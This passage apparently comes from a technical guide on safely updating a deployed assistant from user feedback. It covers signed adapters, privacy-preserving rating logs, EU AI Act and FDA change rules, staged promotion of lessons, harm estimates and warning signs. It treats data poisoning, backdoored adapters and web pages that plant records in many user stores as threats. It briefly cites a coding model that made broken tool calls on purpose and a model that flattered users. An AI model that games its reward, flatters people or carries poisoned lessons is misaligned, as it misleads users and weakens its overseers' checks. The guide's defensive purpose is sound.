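3. Before loading the adapter, the service computes the hash again and checks the signature with her public key.

A valid signature proves that the file and its record haven't changed since someone with the private key signed them. It doesn't prove that the record is true, that the data was clean or that the adapter is safe. A trainer can sign a backdoored adapter, knowingly or not, and anyone who steals the key can sign any file. Kaplan makes the same point about provenance, which identifies who supplied a model but not what the model does.

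The service can check part of the record by training the adapter again from the listed data and comparing the hashes. This requires exactly repeatable training, which X demonstrated on a single graphics processor. A match would show that the listed data produced the file, though that data could still be poisoned.

Checking signatures only at deployment misses adapters loaded later. The serving software vLLM has a setting, off by default, that lets it load adapters while running. With the setting on, anyone who can reach the server can load an adapter, use it and unload it, leaving only a routine log entry. The service should keep this setting off or check the signature at every load. The adapter hash logged with each reply would show which adapter had run.

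### Logs that identify people

To trace a bad update to 20 hostile accounts, the service has to record which account gave each rating. The log will also contain what 99,980 honest people asked, when they worked and which answers they disliked. A log this detailed creates the same risks that Luo and colleagues warn about with stored profiles and memories, which can expose too much about a user, allow others to infer sensitive traits and persist for too long.

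Replacing account names with ordinary hashes gives little protection, because anyone with the customer list can hash all 100,000 names and match them to the log. With a keyed hash, they would also need a secret key. The operators can give that key to a separate team and require two people to approve each lookup. As long as the service holds the key, EU data protection law still treats the log as personal data.

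If the log holds only a single hash of the whole training set, nobody can check that hash after a user's examples are deleted. The service can instead store a keyed hash of each example and a hash of the complete list of those hashes. When a user asks to delete an example, the service removes the text but keeps its hash, so an auditor can still check the list and the remaining examples.

The operators also have to decide how long to keep the link between ratings and accounts. They need it for replay as long as they keep a checkpoint from before those ratings. If their oldest clean checkpoint is three months old, they can't replay an update from last year, so they could reduce older entries to counts. But they then couldn't identify an attacker whose poisoning was discovered after a year.

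Inspection tools can reveal private information about users. Minder and colleagues were able to make a model write text similar to its training data, so someone with a user's adapter might be able to learn what she works on. Access to personal adapters therefore needs the same limits as access to conversations.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems that keep learning apply only to high-risk systems. A general office assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk, but it could if a customer used it to rank job applicants, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

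Article 15 requires developers to design these systems to eliminate feedback loops, where biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible, and to deal with any that remain. For example, if recruiters usually accepted the assistant's top candidates and the service trained on those acceptances, the next checkpoint would favour similar people even more strongly. The article also requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate.

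Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act doesn't prescribe the detailed fields listed above, so a service could comply and still be unable to trace a lesson to a particular rating.

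A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. But under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provisions don't specify whether adding memory records counts as continued learning, though records can change a system's answers as much as training can.

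These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

### Approved changes at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a working procedure for approving changes in advance. A company that wants to sell a medical device with AI can submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 describes three parts:

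- a description of the planned changes, including whether they will be automatic and whether they will be the same on every device;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria set beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

The example service doesn't need FDA approval, but its operators could write a similar plan for the faulty database pattern. The plan might allow one update a month, trained only on examples that pass a security scanner. Each update would have to produce no unsafe code in 300 test requests, refuse harmful requests as often as a checkpoint from three months earlier, and pass a review by expert testers. If it failed any of these tests, the old checkpoint would stay in service. A change to the reward would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

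Per-user adapters fit this approach less easily, since nobody can review 100,000 individual changes. The plan would have to specify an approved training procedure and set limits for every adapter that procedure produces, such as a minimum refusal rate.

A plan can only include tests for problems its writers foresee. Cursor didn't expect Composer to make broken tool calls on purpose, and OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery. Success is also easier to define for a medical device that looks for tumours than for an assistant that gives advice. The operators would therefore still need people to read samples of real replies after each release. Those readers would need the power to stop an update even if it had passed every planned test.

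## Choosing and combining the options for one service

A change plan sets the tests for an update, but the operators must first choose where each lesson should go. They can decide most cases by answering five questions.

1. Who needs the lesson? The answer sets the widest reach it may have. Something that is true for one company should stay out of the shared weights, however well the new checkpoint does in its tests.
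2. Is it a fact, a style or a skill? A fact belongs in a record. A style fits in a line of text or, if that fails, in an adapter. A skill can start as a written instruction if the model is nearly able to do it already. Otherwise it needs training.
3. How fast must it work? Only a record can work from the next request, so if users are losing work today, the operators should write one today, even if they also plan to train.
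4. Who could have planted it? A user's own preference needs little checking if it affects only her. A claim from a web page or a free account needs confirmation from someone the attacker doesn't control.
5. Must it be removable on request? If so, it should stay in a record or in the adapter of the person who can ask for its removal.

The second question produces a label, which offers protection only if the software acts on it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, facts, skills and past events are often the same kind of text entry with different tags, and nothing keeps them apart while the agent runs. The example service should therefore give each type its own permissions, so that an agent never runs a stored "fact" as a procedure.

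### Placing the three lessons

| Lesson | Place | Gate | Undo plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers for one user | A line in her profile | Only her own messages can create it; a test checks that long documents stay complete | Delete the line |
| `fetch_invoice` for 200 staff | A dated record in the company's store | The interface's documentation or a second employee confirms the name, and a test script runs | Revoke the record, filter it from every search and correct any copies |
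| Safe database code for everyone | An instruction in coding prompts now, the shared weights later | All the tests in the change plan, including expert review | Remove the instruction, or restore the earlier checkpoint |

For the first user, the operators should train an adapter only if she keeps deleting opening paragraphs after the profile line has been added. They would then have to test the line and the adapter together, because both would shorten her replies.

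The answers to all five questions favor the same option for `fetch_invoice`. The entry is a fact, 200 people need it today, any of them could have written it incorrectly, and the company may want it deleted when its contract ends.

The database instruction is only text, but it applies to every user who asks for code, so it needs the same tests as a checkpoint. If the operators word it badly, the model might refuse to write any database code.

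### Estimating the harm from a bad lesson

The operators can compare the places with a rough formula:

expected harm = chance that a bad lesson passes × users reached × hours until undone

The result is in user-hours, where one user-hour is one user exposed to the bad lesson for one hour. All the numbers below are invented.

| Where the bad lesson goes | Chance it passes | Users reached | Hours until undone | Expected user-hours |
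|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 0.001 | 100,000 | 72 | 7,200 |
| One private store | 0.05 | 1 | 720 | 36 |
| The company's store | 0.05 | 200 | 720 | 7,200 |
| 2,000 private stores, from one web page | 0.05 | 2,000 | 720 | 72,000 |

The web page does ten times as much expected harm as the shared update, although a single private store looks 200 times safer than the shared weights, even with a much weaker gate. Isolation stops a record from spreading between stores, but it doesn't help when the same text enters each store separately. It may even delay discovery, since each user sees only one odd answer.

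The ranking depends on how soon the operators find the planted record. If they find it in 72 hours instead of 720, the web page's figure falls from 72,000 to 7,200, the same as for the shared weights. At 24 hours it falls to 2,400. A search across all stores for near-identical records could therefore help more than a slightly better filter. The ranking also depends on how many bad lessons pass the shared gate. If 1% pass instead of 0.1%, the figure for the shared weights rises to 72,000 as well.

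The formula covers one attempt. If attackers try to poison the shared weights ten times a year, the yearly total is 72,000 user-hours. If every private store receives one bad record a year, the yearly total for 100,000 stores is 3.6 million user-hours.

An average also doesn't show the size of the worst case. The same filter checks every copy of the web page's text, so it will probably accept nearly all of them or nearly none. The operators therefore face roughly a 5% chance of 1.44 million user-hours. They should also estimate each kind of harm separately, because an hour of overly short replies matters far less than an hour of insecure code.

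### Moving lessons in stages

The first evidence for a lesson is usually weak, so the service can start each lesson where it is easiest to remove.

1. The service saves a candidate with its source. The candidate can affect only the conversation it came from.
2. After a check of the source and the content, it becomes a record in one user's or one company's store.
3. If text has been tried and falls short, a repeated style can go into that user's adapter, provided that the adapter does better on held-out replies.
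4. A skill that many users need can go into the shared weights after independent confirmation, expert review and the full gate.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) is stricter about the first stage and doesn't let an unapproved candidate influence behaviour while it awaits review. That is the right rule for text from outside, but a user who types "shorter" shouldn't have to wait for a reviewer to approve the request.

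*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) offers a rule for promoting lessons that an agent draws from its own work. If s later episodes support a lesson and c contradict it, the agent promotes the lesson when

s ≥ m and s / (s + c) ≥ ρ

where the operator chooses m and ρ. The episode that produced the lesson doesn't count, and any other episode counts once at most. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.9, nine supporting episodes and one contradiction would be enough, while five and one would not. Later evidence can withdraw a promoted lesson, and the system remembers its identity so that the agent can't immediately add it again.

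In that system, promotion moves a lesson from temporary to verified memory. Before moving a lesson into shared weights, the example service would have to count independent people instead of episodes, because one attacker can create any number of episodes. Agents are also unreliable for confirming a lesson. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) warns that repetition by another agent may be mistaken for new evidence.

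Most lessons should stay at the second stage. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) considers weights attractive for knowledge and skills that are stable, frequently reused and well validated. The company has already changed its command name once, so the name isn't stable. Another survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), calls the timing of moving lessons between stages the hard question, and describes the usual ways of condensing episodes into general knowledge as fragile and hard to validate.

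*ENGRAM* (2026) has a useful test for the last move. Before it removes a memory, it compares the updated model without retrieval to the base model with retrieval. For the database lesson, the new checkpoint without the instruction would have to write safe code at least as often as the old checkpoint with it. If it does, the operators should archive the instruction rather than delete it, because the fault will return if they ever restore the old checkpoint without it.

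### What systems gain by moving memory into weights

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had small models play text games without knowing the rules. The model wrote general lessons from its recorded games, and training then moved those lessons into the weights, using a method from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). Training minimises the average over word fragments of

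KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | e, x) )

Here x is the game so far plus the part of the reply already written, e is the set of lessons, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. As with the hints in OpenClaw-RL, the model learns to answer as if the lessons were still in its prompt.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested its office agent on simulated workdays, first with written rules alone and then with rules and a trained LoRA. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) saved pieces of a user's conversations in a searchable store and also used a second network to turn the conversations into an adapter. It tested the store and adapter on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations.

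| Test and model | No lessons | Text only | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban puzzles, Qwen3-4B (Dong, Ye and colleagues) | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4%, lessons no longer in the prompt |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B (Dong, Ye and colleagues) | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1%, lessons no longer in the prompt |
| File tasks with many steps, Kimi-K2.5 (Xia and colleagues) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 16.5%, rules kept |
| File tasks based on fixed rules, Kimi-K2.5 (Xia and colleagues) | 18.2% | 33.8% | 51.9%, rules kept |
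| LoCoMo, Qwen3-4B (Suri and Manocha) | – | 40.6% | 51.6%, store kept |

Written rules nearly doubled success on the kind of file task where the agent mainly had to follow a format, but didn't help at all on the kind where it had to carry out many dependent steps. In one case, the agent had a rule about timestamps and still left a required field out of its file. After training, it wrote all the fields. Xia and colleagues didn't test training without the rules, so their results can't show how much the rules contributed to the final scores. They also used simulated workdays.

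The quality of the lessons mattered in the games. When Dong, Ye and colleagues trained on raw game records instead of extracted lessons, the Sokoban score was 7.8%, almost unchanged from the start. The small Frozen Lake model scored 31.1% with lessons from its own games and 22.7% with lessons from a larger model.

An adapter is a poor substitute for the store. In Suri and Manocha's tests, an adapter by itself scored only 22% to 24% on LoCoMo. When combined with the store, it helped most on questions where the search missed the relevant passage, adding 12 to 15 points. On a second benchmark with longer histories, it added 1.7 to 6.4 points to the store's score, but none of the three gains was clearly different from zero.

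The benefit of adding training to stored context can depend on the training method. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), one reinforcement learning method made agents check their work more while keeping the efficiency gains from stored context. A second method didn't do both consistently.

### What each move costs in removability

Dong, Ye and colleagues used a training method with no reward, so it copies the effects of false lessons as readily as those of true ones. Removing one lesson would mean repeating its whole training round, which used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games.

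The rule library in Xia and colleagues' system only grows, so an operator would have to add a way to revoke rules. Deleting a written rule would then be quick, but the LoRA may have learned the same habit, and unloading the LoRA discards everything else it learned.

Suri and Manocha's network blends all sessions into a state of fixed size, which leaves no separate part to delete. But it builds an adapter in about ten seconds without training for the individual user, so an operator who kept the original sessions could drop the bad one and build a new adapter from the rest. This requires the service to store those private conversations. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that an adapter built from changing text can mix current, outdated and unaffected information.

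Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, tried to make weights forget on schedule. They tested whether a model could recall a fact while it was true and answer "Unknown" after it had expired. Standard methods for continual learning scored up to 0.82 on recall and 0.00 on expired facts. The team's own adapter stores each fact in two of 32 columns of the matrix B, and each column fades at its own rate:

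B_i ← B_i × e^(−Δt/τ_i)

where Δt is the number of days since the last event and τ_i sets how quickly column i fades. On 15 simulated users, this scored 0.56 overall, compared with 0.50 for a retrieval system with similar computing power and 0.55 after that system had training of its own. When the team supplied the true information about each fact's lifespan, the adapter scored 0.65 and retrieval 0.64. Knowing when a fact expires mattered much more than where the system stored it.

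Fading isn't deletion, though. Each fact is stored in two of 32 columns, which allows 496 possible places, and each place shares a column with 60 others. Clearing both columns at once to satisfy a deletion request could damage facts in any of those 60. Shared columns also caused trouble in normal use, because a short-lived fact could make a lasting one fade too fast. A record with an expiry date avoids both problems.

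### The case against the staged design

The model learns slowly under the staged design. Suppose the faulty database pattern appears in 2,000 new web pages a day and the service updates its weights monthly. The service would generate 30,000 faulty pages during the average wait of 15 days, while Cursor could ship a correction the same day. The written instruction is meant to prevent faults during that wait. If it prevents 90% of them, 3,000 faulty pages remain, which is still enough to matter. For skills that software can check reliably, the operators could justify updating the weights more often, with the same tests.

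Three systems also need three gates and three undo procedures, and the systems can contradict one another. The first user's profile might specify long answers while her old adapter keeps shortening them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists such conflicts among the open design choices, along with where a hybrid system should roll back errors. The example service could follow the user's latest explicit instruction and retrain any adapter whose training set includes a revoked record. Running fewer systems would be simpler. The service should begin with records and a monthly shared update, and add adapters only after a test on its own users shows a worthwhile gain over a good profile.

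A deeper objection is that storing records isn't learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't evaluate stored text as if it were how a model learns durably, though it accepts that text is an understandable default while reliable continual updating remains unsolved. The distinction makes no practical difference for the company's command name, because the script works whether the model reads the name from a record or has learned it. But the objection is sound for skills, and Xia and colleagues' results on multi-step tasks support it.

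Skills that nobody can write down should therefore skip the memory stages. Operators can train them into the shared weights from examples written by staff or paid experts, and use customers' failed requests as tests instead of training data. The model then misses some of what it could learn from live use, but an attacker has much less influence over the weights. None of the four experiments on moving memory into weights included an attacker, so the safety argument for staged promotion depends on separate research into poisoning and rollback.

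### Warning signs and responses

Operators should decide in advance how to respond to each sign and authorize someone on duty to carry out the response. The thresholds below are starting points, not measured values.

| Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|
| The reward rises while edits, tool errors, refusals or reply length change by more than 10% | Pause training, read a sample of sessions and correct the reward before the next update |
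| A few accounts supply most of the ratings on one topic | Exclude those ratings and ask the current model plain questions about the topic |
| A new checkpoint passes against the last one but does worse than the one from a month ago | Block the release, find the update where the decline began and retrain from before it |
| Nearly the same record appears in 20 private stores, all from one outside source | Withhold every copy, block the source and tell the affected users |
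| Answers with memory do worse than answers without it in the daily sample | Stop rewriting notes and rebuild them from the original conversations |
| A revoked record appears in any search result | Turn off retrieval from that store until the filter works for every agent |
| A personal adapter predicts new replies no better than the base model | Serve the base model and retrain on recent replies |
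| An adapter or memory store lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests | Stop loading it, then inspect its training examples or records |
| Users complain about exaggerated habits after a change of base model | Unload the old adapters and train new ones on the new model |
| A practice rollback takes longer than the harm estimate assumed | Recalculate the estimate, and tighten the gate or release less often until rollback is faster |
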